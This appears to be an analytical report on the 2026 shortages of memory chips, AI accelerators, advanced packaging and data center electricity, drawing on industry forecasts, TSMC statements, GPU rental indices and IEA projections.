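TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, would account for 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026. Deloitte, citing SemiAnalysis, puts memory at roughly 30 percent of their data center investment.

With either figure, much of the record spending pays for higher prices. The market research firm Gartner (2026) expects DRAM revenue to grow by 247 percent in 2026 and flash revenue by 372 percent. Because shipments are growing so little, average prices have probably at least tripled. If memory is 30 percent of the roughly $730 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend, they are paying $219 billion for memory that would have cost about $73 billion at the previous year's prices. The extra $146 billion is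 a fifth of their spending. If memory's share is 47 percent, the extra cost is almost a third of their spending.

TrendForce's forecast that memory will account for 68 percent of the companies' capital expenditure in 2027 looks too high. TrendForce also expected total capital expenditure to grow by 50 percent that year. For every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $47 goes to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 going to memory and $48 to everything else. They would have to more than double their spending on memory while cutting their combined spending on accelerators, buildings and power equipment. Deloitte's figure for memory's share in 2027 is 36 percent.

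### Who went without

Makers of phones and personal computers cut back most visibly. Shipments of both fell about 20 percent in the third quarter of 2026, TechRadar reports. In November 2025 IDC expected smartphone shipments to fall 0.9 percent in 2026, but by August it expected a fall of 16.7 percent, according to *Demand destruction is now measurable*, which Hetzscholdt (2026) produced with the AI model Claude. An IDC analyst said that phones under $100, of which makers sold 171 million a year, would become "permanently uneconomical". Whether the change is permanent depends on how far memory prices fall after the shortage.

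DRAM now makes up as much as 30 percent of the cost of parts in a phone or laptop, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. If its price has risen 4.5-fold in a year, memory was only about 9 percent of that cost a year earlier, and the parts together now cost 30 percent more. Dell expected to raise computer prices by 15 to 20 percent at the start of 2026, before most of the increase in memory prices. Lenovo and Apple also announced increases, and Microsoft has blamed DRAM for higher prices. Hively (2026) reports in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* that graphics card prices have soared for the same reason.

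Carmakers can't easily change suppliers, because they have to test each component for a long time before they use it. A missing memory chip can delay a whole car, even if the chip is cheap. The telecom company Ericsson said the shortage had made its mobile network base stations more expensive. In the United States, nine industry associations asked the government to intervene.

The shortage has both helped and hurt Samsung. The company made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, about $80 billion, in the third quarter, while its phone and network equipment division lost money.

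Cloud companies got more memory partly because other buyers took less. Suppose that a year ago data centers used 50 units of memory and all other buyers together used 50. If output rises to 104 and the other buyers cut back to 40, data centers get 64, and 10 of their 14 extra units come from the other buyers' cuts. Estimates of data centers' share of all memory produced in 2026 range from 50 to 70 percent. DRAMeXchange notes that cloud companies were more willing to accept price increases, so other customers had to match their prices to get any supply.

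TechInsights argues that high prices have hardly reduced demand, because phones and computers already contain the minimum memory that users expect and AI servers can't work well with less. The fall in device sales gives a rough idea of how little demand responds to price. If device makers bought 20 percent less memory when its price rose 4.5-fold, the price elasticity of their demand was about 0.15. The true figure could be higher if they also put less memory in each device, or lower if sales fell for other reasons.

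TechInsights treats this insensitivity as a reason to expect high prices for years, but it also means that prices could fall steeply if factories produced slightly more than demand. If the whole market had an elasticity of 0.15, a supply 10 percent short of demand would double the price, and a supply 10 percent above demand would nearly halve it.

### How data centers economized

Data center operators have been willing to pay high prices for memory, but they have also economized on it. High costs led some buyers to choose lower-capacity modules to stay within budget, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*. A server with sixteen 48-gigabyte modules instead of 64-gigabyte ones has 25 percent less memory. If memory costs 4.5 times as much per gigabyte as before, the operator still pays about 3.4 times as much for the server's memory.

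Hwang reports that operators are also reusing DRAM from older data centers. This works best when a new server accepts the same kind of module. Processors designed for DDR5 can't use DDR4 directly, so an operator reusing DDR4 has to keep an older server running or add special hardware.

Software can also reduce the need for memory. A model's KV cache often stores each number in two bytes. If a token takes 100 kilobytes of cache, the 63,000 cached tokens in a typical Copilot call fill 6.3 gigabytes. Storing each number in one byte halves that, usually with a small loss of precision. Operators seldom publish how much memory they save this way, and many would use the freed memory to serve more conversations instead of buying less HBM.

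Finance chiefs talk about fitting less DRAM or accepting lower HBM specifications, but Hwang doesn't consider this a sign of weaker demand. That is reasonable if these buyers would return to larger modules at lower prices. But a company that has rewritten its software to need less memory will probably keep the improvement, so some of the demand may not come back.

### New factories

Makers have decided to build many new factories, but few will produce much memory before 2028.

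| Maker | Expected new supply |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix | First additional output from 2027 |
| Micron | Factory in Idaho opens in mid-2027, meaningful output in 2028 |
| Samsung | Effect of expansion in 2028 |
| CXMT (China) | Effect of expansion in 2028 |

The Idaho dates come from Micron's Christopher Moore, quoted in *Someone asked me today how long the DRAM supply shortage would last* (Tom's Guide). The other dates come from a talk by Counterpoint's Kang Kyung-soo, described in *2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어* (황, 2026).

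Even after a factory opens, Micron has to install and adjust the equipment, and customers have to test the chips. The company broke ground in Idaho about three years before Moore spoke in early 2026, and the whole process will take around five years. According to DRAMeXchange, TrendForce expected in July that the industry's new capacity would not reach meaningful production until the second half of 2027, with substantial output coming later.

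CSIS puts the cost of a new memory factory at $15–20 billion, and Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend more than $500 billion on new sites in South Korea over the coming years. Deloitte expects the three largest memory makers' combined capital expenditure to rise by nearly 340 percent between 2024 and 2027.

Deloitte nevertheless says the new supply won't arrive until 2029 or 2030. That is a sensible date for a factory that a company decides to build in 2026, but it doesn't account for factories like Micron's that were already under construction when the shortage began.

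### Chinese producers

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 37.8 percent of DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 28.7 percent and Micron 20.6 percent. Together they had 87 percent, less than the 95 percent that CSIS and others quote. The three Taiwanese makers in TrendForce's ranking, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, had about 3 percent. CXMT probably had most of the remaining 10 percent, which was about $19 billion.

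CXMT is moving into server memory, the same market as its larger rivals. According to TrendForce, its revenue from server memory recently passed its revenue from mobile memory for the first time. Hwang expects much more supply, partly because of China's expansion.

Politics may limit how much CXMT helps buyers outside China. The Pentagon lists the company as linked to China's military, and American technology restrictions limit its access to advanced manufacturing. Apple has asked the American government to allow some use of Chinese memory, while Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron oppose opening the market to Chinese makers. Even memory that CXMT sells only in China could ease the shortage a little, because its customers would buy less from those three.

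As the three largest companies move to newer products, the Taiwanese makers Nanya and Winbond are supplying older kinds of DRAM for consumer electronics. Nanya's revenue grew by almost 60 percent in the third quarter, but the company is too small to change the overall balance of supply and demand.

### What long-term agreements require

In a typical long-term agreement, the manufacturer reserves a quantity of memory for several years and the buyer commits to buying it. Many current agreements also set a maximum price. Evertiq reports that these caps cover nearly half of the volume customers buy, which is one reason TrendForce expects slower price increases in late 2026.

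The ceilings push more of the increase onto other buyers. If half the volume is already at its maximum price, prices on the other half must rise 20 to 30 percent for the average to rise 10 to 15 percent. The effect is smaller when some covered prices are still below their ceilings.

North American cloud companies ordered additional server modules even after signing multi-year supply agreements. According to TrendForce, those extra orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter.

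Under long-term contracts, memory makers give up some income while prices are rising. TrendForce attributes SK Hynix's slower price growth earlier in 2026 to the structure of its long-term contracts. In return, a maker has a committed customer when its new factory opens. Hwang calls the agreements both an earnings buffer and a competitive weapon, which suggests they also protect makers when prices fall. Few of the terms are public, so it is hard to tell how much a buyer would owe if it no longer needed the memory.

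Smaller buyers get the memory that larger customers leave. Module makers, which buy chips and assemble them into the memory sticks sold in shops, expected to receive less supply in 2027 because of agreements with larger customers, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* reports (Han, 2026). *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that, in October, industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters.

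That probably doesn't mean total output, since TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Suppose a maker produces 100 units and sells 50 to cloud companies under agreements and 50 to other buyers. If the cloud companies take 65 the next year, the other buyers get 35, which is 30 percent less than before, even though production hasn't fallen.

Device makers now want the same protection. EconoTimes cites a Korean newspaper report that Apple and Samsung were close to a multi-year DRAM deal starting in 2027.

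### How long the shortage might last

The main forecasts differ more in what they assume about cloud companies' demand than about new factories.

| Forecast | Expected course | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, main scenario | Prices level off in late 2027 and fall from early 2028 | Growth in server shipments slows while supply keeps growing |
| TrendForce, low-demand scenario | Prices fall from the fourth quarter of 2027 | Server makers cut orders and use up their stocks |
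| Kang of Counterpoint | Prices fall 20–30 percent in 2028 | New factories open and technology companies' spending almost stops growing |
| Deloitte | Supply stays tight until 2029 or even 2030 | Cloud companies keep buying |

すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) details TrendForce's November 27 scenarios. The low-demand scenario also allows for stricter American export rules and less investment by smaller AI cloud companies.

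Sellers expect the shortage to last longer. SK Hynix's chief executive has warned that demand could exceed supply until 2030. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese module maker, expects the worst to continue until mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Both companies benefit if customers believe such warnings and buy early.

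IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) makes a more general argument for a long shortage. In it, Soo Kyoum Kim writes that memory is "no longer a cyclical commodity", because each AI service adds lasting demand on top of what earlier services created. But this assumes that companies will keep adding services faster than new factories can supply them with memory.

According to Kang, large technology companies now spend more than 80 percent of the cash from their operations on capital expenditure, up from less than half in the past, and Microsoft spends 96 percent. Kang therefore thinks growth in their spending will slow in 2027 and could be close to zero in 2028, just as new memory factories open. But Kang doesn't expect a glut, because phone and car makers could take the memory that data centers no longer need.

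Flash memory is already close to such a turning point. TrendForce thinks flash contract prices could start falling in the first quarter of 2027 because new capacity will create a surplus, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). But IDC and TechInsights included flash in their case for lasting scarcity, and Gartner expects flash revenue to grow even faster than DRAM revenue in 2026. Strong AI demand doesn't prevent an oversupply of memory, though DRAM could take longer to reach one, partly because it has to share wafers with HBM.

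DRAM demand also showed early signs of weakening in late 2026. Some Chinese cloud companies reduced the amount of server memory they planned to buy in 2027 outside long-term agreements, and North American companies immediately took that supply. TrendForce cut its forecast for DRAM revenue in 2027 to $1.15 trillion, still 69 percent more than in 2026. Suppliers were reviewing their plans because of American politics, new export rules and possible changes in Nvidia's financing of smaller cloud companies.

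By July, investors were already worried that the expansion could cause a glut by 2028 (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). In November, Goldman Sachs thought that 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM in fifteen years but sharply lowered its target prices for Samsung and SK Hynix shares, according to a headline in 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

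### Two very different forecasts of capacity

In September 2026, Hwang forecast that DRAM capacity would rise 50 percent between 2026 and 2028, or about 22 percent a year. Another widely repeated forecast is for growth of only 4.8 percent a year until 2030, or about 10 percent over two years.

Media reports attribute the lower number to SEMI, the trade association of chip equipment makers. Tom's Guide took it from a February 11, 2026 post on X by the analyst Jukan Choi. Choi cites "SEMI's data" but, in the quoted part of the post, doesn't name a report or explain how SEMI measures capacity.

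Timing explains part of the gap. Hwang wrote seven months later, after makers had expanded their plans, and says new supply will arrive more than six months earlier than previously expected. Choi's figure also covers more years, so slower growth after 2028 could lower the average.

The forecasts may also use different units. SEMI often measures capacity in wafers, while memory buyers care about bits. If each year makers process 4.8 percent more wafers and fit 17 percent more bits on each wafer, bit output grows by 50 percent in two years, and the forecasts are compatible. If Hwang also means wafers, the forecasts contradict each other, and Hwang's is the better guide because it is more recent. TrendForce also expects strong growth in the supply of bits through 2028.

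Buyers could still run short of memory as capacity grows if demand grows as fast. But the double-ordering of server memory that Hwang warns about could make demand look larger than it is.

### What memory might cost afterwards

The shortage could end long before prices return to their old level. If the average price is now 4.5 times what it was in the third quarter of 2025, the 20 to 30 percent fall Kang describes would leave it at 3.2 to 3.6 times that level, even without a further rise in 2027.

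Jeff Pu, an analyst at the broker GF Securities, expects a steeper decline. In Pu's main scenario, module prices fall from a peak of $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. The 2028 price equals $1 per gigabit, about what server memory cost at the peak of the 2018 boom. Prices would fall close to their pre-shortage level only in Pu's most extreme scenario, a drop of up to 75 percent.

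## The supply of AI accelerators and advanced packaging

Nvidia, AMD and Google design accelerators, but TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the main chips and joins many of them to their high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### From wafer to accelerator

TSMC prints billions of transistors on a silicon wafer, layer by layer, over several months. Each generation of the process has a name such as "3-nanometer", and a smaller number means a newer process with smaller transistors.

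TSMC then tests the chips and cuts the wafer apart. In advanced packaging, machines place the chips that pass and the HBM on a thin base with very fine wiring. The base sits on a substrate, a layered board that connects the accelerator to the rest of the server. Glass cloth inside the substrate stops it from warping when it heats up. Only a few companies, led by Japan's Nittobo, make the special cloth that large substrates need.

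Testing matters more as packages include more parts, because one bad part can make the whole package unusable. If each package has ten parts, and each part has a 99 percent chance of working, only about 90 percent of packages will work. Makers therefore need to test parts both before and after joining them.

Several of these steps were short of capacity in 2026. In January, TSMC's managers called wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI, ahead of electricity, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Advanced substrates were scarce too, and the shortage held back Intel's server CPUs.

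Larger packages add to the strain because a factory can make fewer of them from each wafer, though each one does more computing. A lithography machine can print at most about 858 square millimeters at once. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, TSMC already mass-produces packages five times that size and is developing ones nine and 14 times that size. By area, a standard wafer has room for at most 16 bases for the current packages, but only five for the largest.

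### How the bottleneck moves

An accelerator maker can finish only as many units as the scarcest part allows. In the following example, each figure is the number of accelerators that could be built with one month's supply of a part.

| Part | At first | After packaging expands | After HBM also expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chips | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| HBM | 90 | 90 | 110 |
| Packaging | 80 | 110 | 110 |
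| Substrates | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| **Finished accelerators** | **80** | **90** | **95** |

Packaging capacity grows by almost 40 percent, but output grows by only an eighth because HBM runs out next. After that, substrates run out.

A shortage of even a cheap part can delay an accelerator. If a $30,000 accelerator can't be finished for lack of a $200 substrate, the accelerator maker would be willing to pay several times the usual price for the substrate, but the substrate maker may need a new factory to produce more.

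A shortage of one part can also distort orders for the others. At first, the company in the example has enough main chips left over each month for 20 accelerators. If it stores these chips and uses them when packaging expands, its orders for wafers could fall while its sales of accelerators rise.

### TSMC's plans

In July TSMC raised its capital budget for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It planned to spend 70 to 80 percent of that on advanced processes and 10 to 20 percent on packaging, testing and related work. In October it raised its forecast for sales growth in 2026 to 44 percent but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The budget is about 35 percent of the year's expected revenue.

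TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction. These are the new ones for its 3-nanometer process:

| Factory | Expected volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Second factory in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Additional factory in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second factory in Japan | 2028 |

TSMC also expects to more than double its annual 2-nanometer capacity in 2027. In the meantime, it is converting 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips and getting more wafers out of existing factories.

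In April, Wei said a factory takes two to three years to build, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes five to seven years. TSMC announced the additional Tainan factory only in October 2026, so it expects to finish that one unusually quickly, perhaps because it is expanding an existing site.

TSMC has not said when supply will meet demand. In June CEO C.C. Wei told shareholders it would be "a long time", according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time before*. In October the company said supply would be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. But the same day Wei said he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests as TSMC expanded, according to 郑 (2026),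 in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. In July he had expected demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030, but wasn't sure whether it would dip before then.

TSMC benefits when customers believe chips will stay scarce, but its statements deserve more weight than most sellers' forecasts because it is spending tens of billions of dollars on the same assumption. It has also sent teams to the United States to check data center construction and power supplies.

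### Why TSMC might build less than customers want

TSMC doesn't take its customers' requests at face value. Wei told analysts in July that each customer tells the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Suppose the market will buy 100 accelerators, but three designers expect to sell 70, 35 and 25. Together they ask for 130, even though none of them asks for more than it expects to sell.

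TSMC also risks less by building too little than a company with strong rivals would, because its customers mostly have to wait, while a rival's disappointed customers may leave for good. The rule for buyers unsure of their sales applies to factories too. The less a missing unit costs compared with an idle one, the less a company should build. If being one unit short costs TSMC $2 and an idle unit costs it $3, it should build enough to meet demand with a probability of only 2/(2 + 3), or 40 percent. Shortages would then be more likely than not, even if TSMC had predicted demand as well as anyone could.

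A supplier with few rivals can also profit by keeping goods scarce and raising prices, but TSMC has done less of this than the memory makers. In the third quarter it kept 66.4 percent of its revenue after production costs. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company that kept 86 percent. He said TSMC would not suddenly multiply its prices by four or five, because its customers couldn't survive that. Much of the profit from scarcity therefore goes to companies that sell accelerators or rent them out. This may be changing, as *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that in October supply chain sources saw TSMC using its bargaining power more openly.

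TSMC seems more likely to have been cautious than to have deliberately limited supply. Wei said in October that the company had no intention of leaving business to others, and analysts expect it to spend much more in 2027. Their average forecast is $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

The supply of chipmaking equipment may also limit TSMC's expansion. In July the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its plans, but by October it described that supply as tight.

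### What other manufacturers could add

Intel could help soonest with packaging. Its EMIB-T method connects chips through small pieces of silicon embedded in the substrate, so it doesn't need the large base that TSMC's method uses. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, welcomed it in July because customers who package their chips elsewhere can buy more wafers from TSMC. Packaging brought in only slightly more than 10 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025. But EMIB-T still needs advanced substrates, which Intel says are scarce.

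New sources of wafers would take longer. Samsung has plenty of money from its memory business and Intel has support from the American government, but Wei estimated that a customer needs about five years to learn a new manufacturer's process, make test chips and prepare for production. Wei has an obvious interest in saying so, and customers already working with Samsung or Intel will need less time.

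Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip factory project called Terafab. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of the capacity, but insists on running any factory involved. Such a deal could give TSMC more room to expand, but it would not add a supplier independent of TSMC.

China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines because of export controls. It can make fairly advanced chips with older machines, but this takes more steps and usually produces more faulty chips. Chinese accelerators can ease shortages inside China but will do little for American cloud companies.

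### What accelerators cost to rent

Rental prices are a more direct measure of accelerator scarcity than sellers' statements. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 companies each month about what they pay or charge for one-year rentals of Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022. Its *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis sells research and arranges some rentals, but its estimate roughly matches the 30 percent increase that Epoch AI reported for early 2026.

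The trading platform Ornn tracks hourly rates for several chips, including the newer H200 and B200.

| Date in 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | not given | $2.03 | $2.31 |
| Mid-April | not given | $3.15 | $4.95 |
| Late May | $2.63 | not given | not given |
| Early August | $2.69 | not given | not given |
| September 7 | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |

The March and April figures come from Tunguz. The H200's rate was calculated from the difference between it and the B200's. The May figure is from *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to a competing index. The others are from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

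The two series are not comparable. In March the one-year price of an H100 was slightly higher than Ornn's rate for the much faster B200. Short-term rates are also volatile. In May Ornn's H100 rate rose to about $3.20 and then fell to $2.63, while Silicon Data's competing index rose steadily to $2.64.

In mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour according to an index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The transaction price was 61 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's figure from a year earlier. The contracts behind the two figures differ, so the exact increase is uncertain, but the rental price almost certainly rose.

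### What a rise or fall in rents means

An old chip's rent normally falls when a better one arrives. If a B200 does 2.3 times the work of an H100 and rents for $4.60, customers should pay at most $2 for the H100, and less once they account for its higher electricity use per task. An old chip can keep its price only if customers can't get enough new ones at close to the cost of supplying them.

Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to fall as B200s arrived. But demand from coding agents and image and video generation grew faster than supply, and SemiAnalysis reports that owners renewed some H100 contracts at the same rates as two or three years earlier. Expensive memory also made new servers so costly that some operators delayed or abandoned purchases. The memory shortage therefore caused part of the rise in rents.

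Changes in total supply can look larger in the rental market than they are. Suppose AI developers hold 90 of every 100 accelerators under long contracts. If they take two more, everyone else has eight instead of ten, or 20 percent fewer.

High rents support the claim that accelerators can earn money for six years, but only while the shortage lasts. 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that unused computing time cannot be stored. An owner with idle chips is therefore better off accepting any price above the running cost. An H100 and its share of the cooling use a little over a kilowatt, so their electricity costs roughly 11 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. In a glut, rents could fall very far.

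If rents fell only for the H100, customers would probably be moving to newer chips. If rents for all chips fell while the chips stayed busy, supply would be catching up with demand. Falling rents and idle chips would suggest that operators had built too much or that demand had weakened. SemiAnalysis considers the share of chips in use a better early sign than posted short-term prices, which providers seldom change.

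### Has efficiency eased the shortage?

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount of arithmetic an accelerator does per dollar of purchase price had been growing by about 30 percent a year, and the amount per watt by about 40 percent. Only part of this comes from better manufacturing. TSMC's next major process, due in volume in 2028, should use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed than its 2-nanometer process, which entered volume production in late 2025. That is an efficiency gain of roughly 10 to 15 percent a year. The rest has to come from changes such as better chip designs and less precise arithmetic.

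Customers do not automatically get the benefit. The following comparison combines Nvidia's specifications with Ornn's rental prices from September 7.

| | H100 | B200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion 16-bit operations per second | 989 | 2,250 | 2.3 |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Maximum power, watts | 700 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| Rent per hour | $3.28 | $6.75 | 2.1 |

The B200 does about 60 percent more arithmetic per watt, but only about 10 percent more per dollar of rent. During a shortage, owners of the new chip can charge for most of the extra work it does. If B200s become plentiful, competition should push owners to pass more of the saving on to customers.

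Software and better-balanced hardware have also helped. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew faster than its raw computing power, which implies that each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents in November 2026 as a year earlier.

Even so, accelerators stayed scarce because customers found uses for the extra capacity. Longer requests from coding agents probably used some of it. Larger models may have used some too, but the leading developers rarely publish model sizes.

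In October, Wei said that wider use of open models would make AI more efficient and easier to adopt, and that this would require more advanced chips. This is the Jevons argument that greater efficiency increases demand, and Wei's company makes the chips. Full data centers can't confirm it during a shortage, because the shortage could keep them full even if efficiency didn't increase demand.

Energy efficiency also hasn't kept up with the growth in computing capacity. If the world's AI chips did 2.6 times as much arithmetic as a year earlier, as Epoch AI estimates, and 1.4 times as much per watt, they would need almost 1.9 times as much electricity.

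## Electricity, grid connections and local consent

If the electricity that AI chips need almost doubles each year, someone has to generate it and deliver it to the data centers. A country may generate too little in total, the lines and substations at a particular place may be too small to carry more, or manufacturers may be unable to supply equipment such as gas turbines and transformers quickly enough. People often call all of these a power shortage, but they need different remedies, since a new power plant doesn't help a data center that is waiting for a power line.

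### How much electricity data centers use

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA is an intergovernmental organization whose energy forecasts are widely used.

In April 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030. In November its annual *World Energy Outlook* gave a figure of roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The November figure comes from the "stated policies" scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into force, and doesn't assume that governments keep all their pledges (Evans, 2026, *IEA*). AI facilities account for about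 three quarters of the projected increase in demand, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

A one-gigawatt data center running at full power all year would use 8.76 TWh (1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours). At an average load of 80 percent, it would use 7.0 TWh, or 1.4 percent of the projected 515 TWh increase.

| Average load | Electricity used in a year | Share of the projected increase | One-gigawatt data centers that would use the whole increase |
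|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4 TWh | 0.9% | 118 |
| 80% | 7.0 TWh | 1.4% | 73 |
| 100% | 8.8 TWh | 1.7% | 59 |

*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the count comes from satellite measurements of sites already under construction. At 80 percent load, these sites would use 350 TWh a year, about two thirds of the projected increase of 515 TWh. The true figure is probably lower, because O'Sullivan also gives 120 gigawatts as the new capacity expected by the end of the decade, which implies an average load of only about 49 percent. Some of the sites will open late in the period, and operators leave room for peaks.

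The forecast assumes that AI growth will slow considerably. In April, the IEA expected AI data centers to triple their electricity use by 2030, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. If their use nearly doubled every year, it would triple in less than two years. The November figure is therefore a forecast of what companies will manage to build, and they might use much more if chips and power were unlimited. The IEA believes that delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding growth back. It also warns that growth will depend on the returns investors expect from AI, so the forecast isn't independent evidence that demand will last.

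### Total generation

The world as a whole generates enough electricity for data centers. Global electricity use should rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, an account of an earlier IEA report. Data centers would cause about a tenth of that growth, and the rest would come from sources including industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning.

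Electricity supply is growing too. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable generation will rise by about 1,000 TWh a year. Data centers need about 100 TWh more each year on average. But other users also want the new electricity, and more than half of it comes from solar panels, which produce nothing at night. A data center that runs around the clock also needs storage or another source.

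Many of the large AI data centers are in the United States. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that American electricity use will rise by close to 2 percent a year until 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade. That growth is modest by historical standards, but utilities and equipment makers had sized their staff and factories for slower growth.

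### Connecting to the grid

A grid operator has to plan for the hour when customers use the most electricity. Suppose the lines into a district can carry 1,000 megawatts, and the district's demand peaks at 900. A data center that draws a constant 300 megawatts would overload the lines by 200 megawatts on the busiest evening of the year. The operator therefore makes it wait for a new line, even if the district normally uses only 600 megawatts, which would leave enough capacity for the data center.

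O'Sullivan gives these typical waits:

| What the developer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| The data center itself | 2–3 years |
| A power transformer | 2–4 years, and up to 5 for the largest |
| A high-voltage line or substation | about twice as long as the data center |
| A wider expansion of the grid | 10–15 years |

The article summarizes the IEA's November report but doesn't make clear which waiting times come from the agency, so they are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

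Developers can build a data center while they wait for its grid connection. If the building takes three years and the line takes six, a developer who applies for the line three years before starting construction will have power when the building is finished. One who applies when construction starts will have a finished building without power for three years. Slow connections therefore delay the most recent projects most, and the rush to build AI data centers is recent.

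Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in grid connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026). Data centers account for only part of that total, which also includes power plants and batteries.

Connection queues made up only of data centers can also be misleading. The IET reports that 140 proposed data centers in Britain could together require 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand. That is as much as all 93 large AI sites the IEA counted worldwide, and Britain is very unlikely to build that much. A developer that needs one site may apply for several and keep whichever gets a connection first, as chip buyers order more than they need during a shortage. If each developer applies for three sites but needs only one, the queue is three times as long as real demand, and grid operators waste time studying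 projects that nobody will build.

The same caution applies to Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, where the IEA sees the greatest strain. Planned projects there far exceed what the local grids can now support, Asianet Newsable reports, and the IEA doesn't expect companies to build them all. Even so, the shortage is real. If a region had proposals for three times its spare capacity and two thirds of them were duplicates, the remaining projects would still use all of it.

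### Turbines and transformers

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity, and a large data center needs several to reduce the voltage from a high-voltage line to a level its equipment can use. Buyers used to wait 6 to 12 months for a power transformer. According to O'Sullivan, they now wait 2 to 4 years because manufacturers had not prepared for demand to jump everywhere at once. Copper is also scarce. A data center with permission to connect may still have to wait for a transformer, and so may the power plant that would supply it.

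Gas turbines are the other major bottleneck. *AI boom means US is now investing more in fossil fuel power* cites IEA figures showing that American investment in gas power tripled in 2025, partly because turbine prices had soared, so new capacity grew by less than spending. If each plant cost 50 percent more, three times the money would pay for only twice the capacity.

If a manufacturer delivers 10 gigawatts of turbines a year and has orders for 40, a new customer waits four years. Raising output by half would cut the wait to two years and eight months, but only if orders didn't grow in response. Turbine makers, like memory makers, risk a glut if they expand too much.

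These equipment shortages don't have to be permanent, because factories can make more transformers and turbines. Grid connections are harder to speed up, because a new line crosses many people's land and money alone doesn't shorten the process of getting permission.

### Local votes against data centers

On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution.

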